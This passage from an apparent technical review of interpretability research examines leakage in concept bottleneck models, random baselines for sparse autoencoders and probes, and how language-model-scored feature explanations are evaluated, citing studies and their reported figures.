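| Random phrases | 89.2% | 68.5% | 52.2% |
| LaBo | 90.9% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| Linear classifier on the embedding | 94.6% | 77.5% | 71.7% |

Wang and Paschke express the benefit of meaningful concepts as a relative gain:

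gain = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random ones) ÷ accuracy with random ones

LaBo's gain is 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on birds. The choice of concepts therefore clearly matters for birds, but most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on it. Even the gain on birds doesn't prove that each score measures the concept it is named after. Phrases about beaks and feathers may correspond to directions along which CLIP's embeddings of bird species differ, whether or not a bird needs an orange beak to score high for "orange beak".

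### Capping the number of concepts per decision

Rebuilding a classifier from random directions requires many scores at once. If each decision can use only a few concepts, much less of the embedding gets through. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, measure this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they compute

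contribution of a concept = |concept score × its weight for the class|

The NCC is the number of concepts, counted from the largest contribution down, needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, averaged over all images and classes. If the contributions for one image and class are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10. The top two concepts add up to 9 and the top three to 9.6, so the count is 3. A penalty on the weights during training lowers the NCC to a chosen level.

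De Santis and colleagues tested the cap on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They took their concepts from directions inside a trained network and had GPT-4.1 name them and mark which photographs showed them. For the random version, they used names such as "bird pizza", and GPT-4.1 again marked the photographs. The real concepts gave higher accuracy than the random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but similar accuracy at 10 or more. With real concepts and an NCC of 5, the model reached 73.7%, so the cap reduced accuracy only slightly from the original network's 76.7%.

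The cap does not eliminate leakage, meaning class information in a concept score beyond what the concept's name expresses. De Santis and colleagues note that classifiers built on random words still scored far above chance with the cap. This may be partly because the cap applies to each class separately. The model chooses among 200 classes, so it can use many different scores even if it uses only five for each class.

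A cap on how many scores a decision uses can also fail because of how the concepts are labeled, which can let a single score identify the class. VLG-CBM, an earlier method, assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in photographs of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, every photograph marked as showing it is of that species, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. With random words, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. When De Santis and colleagues had it look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

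Wang and Paschke limit the concepts available to each decision by arranging the classes in a tree. On CIFAR-10, the first decision separates animals from vehicles, and later decisions separate smaller groups, with different concepts for each decision. A tree with four decision points and 60 concepts scored 91.6% with real concepts and 76.5% with random phrases. The ordinary model scored 89.2% with random phrases. When each decision point received as many random phrases as the ordinary model had in total, the tree did about as well as the ordinary model. The tree's lower score with random phrases thus comes from having few concepts at each decision point. Even so, 76.5% is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

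### Measuring leakage against true concept labels

Nobody can say what the correct score for "bird pizza" would be. When people have labelled real concepts, however, researchers can compare the information in a model's scores with the information in the labels. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept,

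leakage = (information the score gives about the class − information the true label gives about it) ÷ total uncertainty about the class

They count negative values as zero and average over concepts.

Suppose four species are equally common, so identifying one takes 2 bits of information. Species A and B have red wings, but C and D do not, so the true label for "red wings" gives 1 bit. A model scores this concept 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Every score is correct when rounded to present or absent, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score identifies the species, which gives all 2 bits. The leakage is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

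A related metric measures how much information each concept score contains about other concepts, beyond what the true labels contain. If red wings and long tails are unrelated in the data but their scores rise and fall together, the "red wings" score contains information about tails.

An older check is to replace a model's concept scores with the true labels. If the model's final layer depends on extra information in the scores, its accuracy should fall. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on concepts and on classes. Given the true concept labels, one did as well as a final layer trained on those labels, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The second model was trained with a tenth of the weight on concept accuracy. Correcting its concept scores would often have made its predictions worse.

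Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. But the new score measures each concept separately, so the average leakage per concept can be small even when the final layer recovers the class from all the concept scores together. This can happen when many random concepts each carry little information about the class but jointly determine it, as the pizza and invoice scores jointly determined the embedding.

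Parisini and colleagues treat models with binary concept scores as free of leakage if the concept detector and the final layer are trained separately. Whether these models are free of leakage depends on what the concept labels describe, and the usual labels for CUB are a problem.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. For each of its 11,788 photographs, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes were visible. Researchers usually work with 112 of these and replace the individual answers with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A cardinal photographed from behind is still labelled with the typical belly colour for cardinals.

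Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level labels match the workers' answers for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test of concept accuracy, but the standard models they trained scored about 95%. Each species has a unique set of labels, so a model can match every label by recognising the species and outputting the labels for it, without examining the beak or wings. It can do this even if its concept scores are rounded.

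To estimate how much the concepts themselves reveal, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' answers instead of images. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with over 70% for widely used concept models. The concepts could allow higher accuracy than 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and an image can show degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. The gap therefore shows only that the models use information missing from the recorded answers.

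To trace the extra information, they trained a simple classifier on each model's concept scores. If this classifier did worse than the model itself, the model was probably using information besides the scores. They applied this test to a standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and predicts the species from the lists.

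| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its concept scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Standard | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The concept embedding model's visible scores do not account for all of its accuracy. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden lists came within two points of the model's accuracy in both cases, so the lists contained the information missing from the scores.

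In the standard model, nearly all the accuracy can be recovered from the scores, so the scores must contain the extra information. The scores of the version trained on per-image labels identified the species 52% of the time even when rounded to present or absent, better than the workers' own answers did. Leakage could explain this, but a network trained on thousands of noisy answers may also average out some of the workers' mistakes.

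### Limiting the network to small patches

An ordinary network can use the whole photograph to score "brown wing", including the head and the background. Saralajew and colleagues limited this by using BagNet, a type of CNN in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image. A concept's score is its highest value across all the squares, so a single square determines it. They trained the networks to predict species-level concept labels but not the species, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores.

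| What one score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covers about 2% of the area. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet-50's concept scores comes from outside a local patch, and note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% supported by the workers' answers.

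The drop from 72% to 43% reflects more than leakage. A small patch also hides legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing or a pattern that covers the whole breast, and BagNet may differ from ResNet-50 in other ways. The closeness of 43% to 37.5% may also be partly a coincidence. When the patch-limited network was trained on per-image labels, which are the fairer comparison, its scores supported only 25.2% accuracy.

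Training on the species label had a clearer effect. When the patch-limited network learned concepts and species together, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

Patches also let researchers check where a score comes from. CUB records the position of each body part, and Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the highest-scoring patch was near the part named in the concept. With species-level labels, this happened for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. The head reveals a lot about a bird's species, and the network often used it to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. Small patches limit how much of the image a score can use, but which patch the network learns to use depends on the labels.

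### Hiding the named body part

If a score for "striped wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score. This edit needs a baseline, just as suppressing shape or texture does, so Saralajew and colleagues compared it with blurring random regions and unrelated body parts.

The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034 when the named part was blurred. That was 0.017 more than for a random region and 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. So the model responded to the blurring, but someone reading its concept scores would hardly have noticed. Some of the changed predictions may come from blurring any part of the image, and the rate of changed predictions for random regions would show how many.

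In the patch-limited network, by contrast, blurring the body part a concept describes lowered that concept's score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random region did. This network's scores run from −1 to 1, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Most of the drop came from blurring the head, which lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

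The concept embedding model didn't lower its score for a striped wing when the wing disappeared, partly because of its training labels. These labels are assigned by species, so they count a striped wing as present even when it is out of sight. The model learned to predict what the species typically looks like, which is reasonable but isn't what a user would take the score to mean.

### A defence of leakage

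Some researchers object to treating all leakage as a defect. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some properly localised leakage to be both accurate and open to useful correction. Saralajew and colleagues cite this argument, agree with it, and consider CUB's list of concepts incomplete. Without leakage, a CUB model might lose about half of its accuracy.

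Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which an incomplete list of concepts is dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list has no concept for this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase that information.

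Both arguments can be right, because extra information improves the predictions but makes a named score misleading when it is hidden in that score. Designers can instead give the final layer additional, unnamed inputs. Tapli and colleagues object that this undermines interpretability, since part of the prediction no longer depends on concepts that people understand. Separate inputs would at least let a user see how much of a decision the named concepts leave unexplained, provided that the named scores stay free of leakage.

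### Do concept models help people decide?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models improve people's decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. Nobody received feedback.

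The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, see the model's label, see the label and six concepts, or see both and be able to change the concepts. Changing a concept updated the model's label.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

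Concepts added 2 to 4 percentage points over the label alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The model alone would have scored 80%.

Some narrower results favour the concepts. On emails that the model misjudged, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly used the feature as intended. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. The people who changed concepts may also have been more attentive, but Bogani and colleagues think this can't fully explain the result, because excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference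 in the email study.

They conclude that concept models help when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. The sparrow study met these conditions better than most real uses would. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand, which removed the mismatch that Saralajew and colleagues found in CUB. They also trained the concept detectors separately from the final layer, which limits leakage. They did not compare models with different amounts of leakage, so we don't know from this study whether people would notice it or make worse decisions because of it. The researchers used only six concepts to avoid overloading participants, while the usual CUB models have 112.

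## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions in a model's activations, and people or language models name them afterwards, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts from concepts that people have chosen. Researchers mostly use SAEs on language models, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

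Suppose an activation x consists of n numbers. SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction f, and only a few are active at a time:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, with m much larger than n and most of the a's equal to zero

An SAE tries to recover this sum from x alone. Its encoder computes m numbers, called latents, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

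z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most latents to zero. Column j of W_dec is the direction that belongs to latent j. In the classic version, training minimises the average of

squared length of (x − x̂) + λ × sum of the latents

where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards few and small latents. For example, suppose x = (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild x exactly with latents of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third does so alone with a latent of 2, so training prefers it.

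Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains several nested SAEs of increasing size.

If the learned directions match the network's own features, each latent stands for one thing, and the active latents form a short, readable list of what the network is representing. Early SAEs on small language models had latents for DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers also adjust individual latents to see how the model's output changes. But nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores.

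### Recovering known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, each with a random strength. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

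The reconstruction score was explained variance, which is the same quantity as the FVE of the natural language autoencoders. The recovery score for each true direction was its cosine with the closest latent direction.

When all directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, the most frequent directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%.

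The SAEs recovered almost only the frequent directions, so the percentages understate how much of the data they captured. With these frequencies, the most frequent fraction q of directions accounts for roughly 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all activity, so the top 8% account for about 55% and the top 43% for about 99%. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations without finding their components.

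It is debatable whether 67% to 71% is good reconstruction. The data contain no noise, so the true directions with the right strengths would explain 100% of the variance. An encoder may not be able to find those strengths, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Training an encoder on the true directions would show the most variance an SAE could explain.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it has one active direction for every five dimensions, while the SAEs the researchers trained on a real model mostly used about one for every 14. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the directions best. One TopK SAE and one BatchTopK SAE explained almost the same share of the variance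 there, 90% and 89%, but the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose key parts were random. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,304 dimensions at each layer, and gave each SAE 73,728 latents. The three baselines were:

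- Frozen Decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns freely.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder again learns freely.
- Frozen Encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

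They compared the versions on explained variance and three tests of usefulness. For interpretability, one language model describes when a latent is active, and another uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new passages. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and trains a simple classifier on that latent. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there.

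The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. For probing, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, and for editing they scored 0.73 and 0.72. No single baseline achieved all three baseline scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
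| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Of the random baselines, the Frozen Decoder had the best probing score and the Soft-Frozen Decoder had the best editing score. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing. Relative to that score, the Soft-Frozen Decoder kept about 72% of the trained SAE's advantage when the probe used one latent, and 64% when it used five. The researchers drew the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions weren't purely random.

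An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at preserving the others. At layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained SAEs. On Meta's larger Llama-3-8B, one frozen version explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in probing, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527. The close scores on those layers therefore show little except that no version edited well. At layer 12, the trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs both scored far above 0.5, so their match there is informative.

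The researchers compared the trained SAE with five frozen variants, using two SAE designs and three layers from the two models, which gave 30 comparisons for each test. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

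### How random the softest baseline is

The Soft-Frozen Decoder does best overall among the baselines, but it is also the least random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely. Since 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, this leaves 36% of the squared length free.

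That is a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304 = 0.02. If u is a meaningful direction, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about 29 times the typical chance value. Several latents combined can get even closer to u. If ten equally active latents share the same u, their free parts add up to a length of 6, while their random parts point in different directions and add up to only about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine of 0.92 with u.

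Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can match a given direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is consistent with the example above, because latents can represent a direction approximately or jointly without any one of them matching it exactly.

The researchers also tried stricter limits on the directions:

| Minimum cosine | Squared length left free | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
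| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Editing performance remained well above its floor even when only 10% of each direction was free to change. This is better evidence for the paper's argument than the original setting, although the free part can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a meaningful direction, 15 times the chance value. The paper uses this baseline because ordinary SAEs also improve quickly while their directions barely move. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to their starting values.

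Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines used a fully trained encoder, so a high score for either baseline doesn't show that randomly chosen latents are interpretable. The Frozen Encoder tests that more directly, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

### Language models with random weights

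The other way to build a random baseline is to train the SAE normally on a network that has learned nothing, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks to test saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with language models from the Pythia family, choosing sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared SAEs trained on the following versions:

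- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads;
- the model as it was before training began;
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

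The researchers took 100 latents from each SAE and scored automatic descriptions of them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

The noise control suggests an explanation, because it removes the consistency in how a random network processes each token. With that consistency, the word "the" produces a recognisable pattern in the network's activations. An SAE can devote a latent to that pattern, and a language model can describe the latent as "the word 'the'". The description is correct, but it is about the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

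Sparse structure in the input can also survive random layers. If an input is a sparse sum Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, but their directions are now given by WD. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made even structureless noise easier to encode sparsely, so some of the sparsity may come from the network's design. They leave open which effect is larger in language models.

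To look for a difference that the scores don't show, they measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy alone can't measure abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy. A latent is a better candidate for an abstract feature if it has both high entropy and an accurate description.

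### The autoencoders or the metrics

Both groups later put more of the blame on the metrics. The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes that current metrics can't show that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and it explicitly makes no judgment about SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues replaced their first title, which was about SAEs interpreting random transformers, with one about metrics. They also state that their results do not show that SAEs fail to capture what training adds.

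The revised conclusion fits the evidence better, because an SAE could find a network's true features and still score no higher than a frozen SAE on a test that frozen SAEs can pass. On the artificial data, however, three SAE designs failed to find directions that were known to be there.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives independent evidence that the metrics are weak. Chanin evaluated the same SAE, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single scores. For probing with one latent, this threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues report. For interpretability it was 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real. For editing it was only 0.004, but this accounts for noise in the test, not for differences between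 training runs. The editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so a gap of 0.01 is not evidence of a real difference.

Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On probing with one latent, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable of the metrics that don't measure reconstruction. Running the frozen baselines on this newer version would show whether their close match with trained SAEs was partly due to a noisy test.

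According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, some defenders of SAEs, including the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, replied that they accepted Heap and colleagues' results but thought the automatic description method could partly explain them, which is also a criticism of the metric.

A more constructive reply is to use a test that random features fail. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) designed their test with the results of Heap and colleagues in mind. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks down a model's computation into sparse features. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method groups features under labels such as "Texas" and "Austin". To test the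 labels, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital.

The labelled groups succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random groups with the same number of features at each layer. Random features might fail because they have little influence, so the researchers also chose features by their influence on the answer, ignoring the labels. In 49 swaps towards Texas, features chosen this way succeeded at most 6 times, compared with 40 for the labelled groups. For the first names of painters, the success rates were 18.9% for labelled groups and 1.1% for random ones.

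This is good evidence for the labels, but it doesn't show that the features had to be learned, because the random groups came from the same trained dictionary as the labelled ones. Repeating the experiment with a transcoder whose directions were frozen at random values would test whether the learning was necessary.

### Probes and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

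*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in several forms. It defines a dead salmon as an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its main example uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. The researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT network with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Some components of these averages correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

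A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't account for the probe's ability to classify sentiment. The averaged activations of a random network still preserve information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to mean a negative review, even though the network never learned anything about sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researchers apply the same method to B networks with random weights and compute

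p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained network, p = (7 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1) = 0.08. If none do, p = 1 ÷ 101 = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks. Adding 1 to both counts treats the trained network as one more draw, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold.

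The researchers ran this test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each:

- Sentiment: probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Later layers did show a growing advantage.
- Parts of speech, such as noun or verb: only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- Places: the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and the final layers were clearly better.

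The other layers may still contain grammatical information despite the results for parts of speech. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a network that preserves each word's identity also preserves much of its grammar. The comparison with a random network measures what training adds to that. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything.

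Even a significant probe result shows only that the information is available in the activations. Showing that the network uses it would require changing the information and observing the output.

### What a random network cannot rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed or the data, or arises by chance from too many tests.
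- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe shows that sentiment is readable from the activations, and someone reports that the network computes sentiment.

The uncorrected correlations are an estimation error that ordinary statistics can fix. Comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches because it shows how much of a score can be achieved without learning. It does little to address non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

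A small example from the paper shows why. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If you switch off B by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so a circuit containing only A explains the behaviour perfectly, as does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so you can't choose between them by preferring the simplest explanation.

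A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If you set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A. Only the explanation that uses both A and B predicts every result. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

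SAEs face a version of this problem because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that the true directions may not be uniquely determined without strong assumptions. Beating a frozen baseline would show that an SAE had learned something, but another trained SAE with different directions might also beat that baseline.

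### A random dictionary in a fine-tuning study

Random baselines can also show which part of a finding depends on a trained SAE. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied one to their own result in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They studied how Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, changes when it is fine-tuned on 900 examples to call software functions.

They used SAEs from two layers of the original model and measured how strongly each pair of latents, one from each layer, was active together on 500 texts. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs and compared the lists before and after training:

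distance = 1 − (pairs on both lists ÷ distinct pairs on either list)

The distance between the original model and the retrained ones was 0.057 to 0.061. Two retrained models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Changing the seed alone could therefore produce more than half of the apparent effect of training, but not all of it.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the trained SAE encoders with random directions, keeping the number of latents and the number active the same, and still detected that training had changed the model. Detecting the change therefore didn't require a trained SAE, and they conclude that one is needed only to name features. They used a single random draw and judged the result against repeated runs of a different training method, so the control is less thorough than the main experiment.

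The number of repeated runs also limits how low the p-value can go, for the same reason as in the test with random networks. With k runs, the minimum is 1 ÷ (k + 1), so their four main runs could not get below 0.2, however large the effect. They later did 20 runs, and all 20 retrained models were further from the original than any two were from each other, which gives p = 0.048.

The trained SAE did allow a more specific description. Most of the pairs that disappeared in the retrained model but survived another kind of training involved one latent, which is active on numbers, spaces and formatting marks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give less weight to boilerplate text. To test whether a causal connection had weakened, they switched off the latents that had been paired with this one. The effect on it was no weaker in the retrained model than in the original,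 so the lost pairs show only that the latents were active together less often, not that the connection between them had changed.

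## Explanation scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones for interpretability. Two language models produced these scores: an explainer wrote an explanation of each internal feature, and a scorer used it to predict where the feature was active. A separate worry is that the scorer may be able to make these predictions without the explanation, just as a classifier can often label a sentence pair from the hypothesis alone.

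### How a language model scores an explanation

The approach dates from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of these explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

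Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAEs. Their explainer sees 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. A scorer then uses the description in one of several ways, including these three:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token of a set of passages.
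- Detection: the scorer reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer reads passages in which some tokens carry marks, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

The simulation score is a pooled correlation. If a is a token's true activation and p the predicted one,

r = sum of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) ÷ √[sum of (a − mean a)² × sum of (p − mean p)²]

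"Pooled" means that the sums and means run over the tokens of all passages together. Detection and fuzzing have yes-or-no answers, which researchers often score by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

A positive is an item for which "yes" is correct. An early test by the research group EleutherAI had 50 positives, which were passages that activated the feature, and 20 passages that did not. Always answering "yes" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

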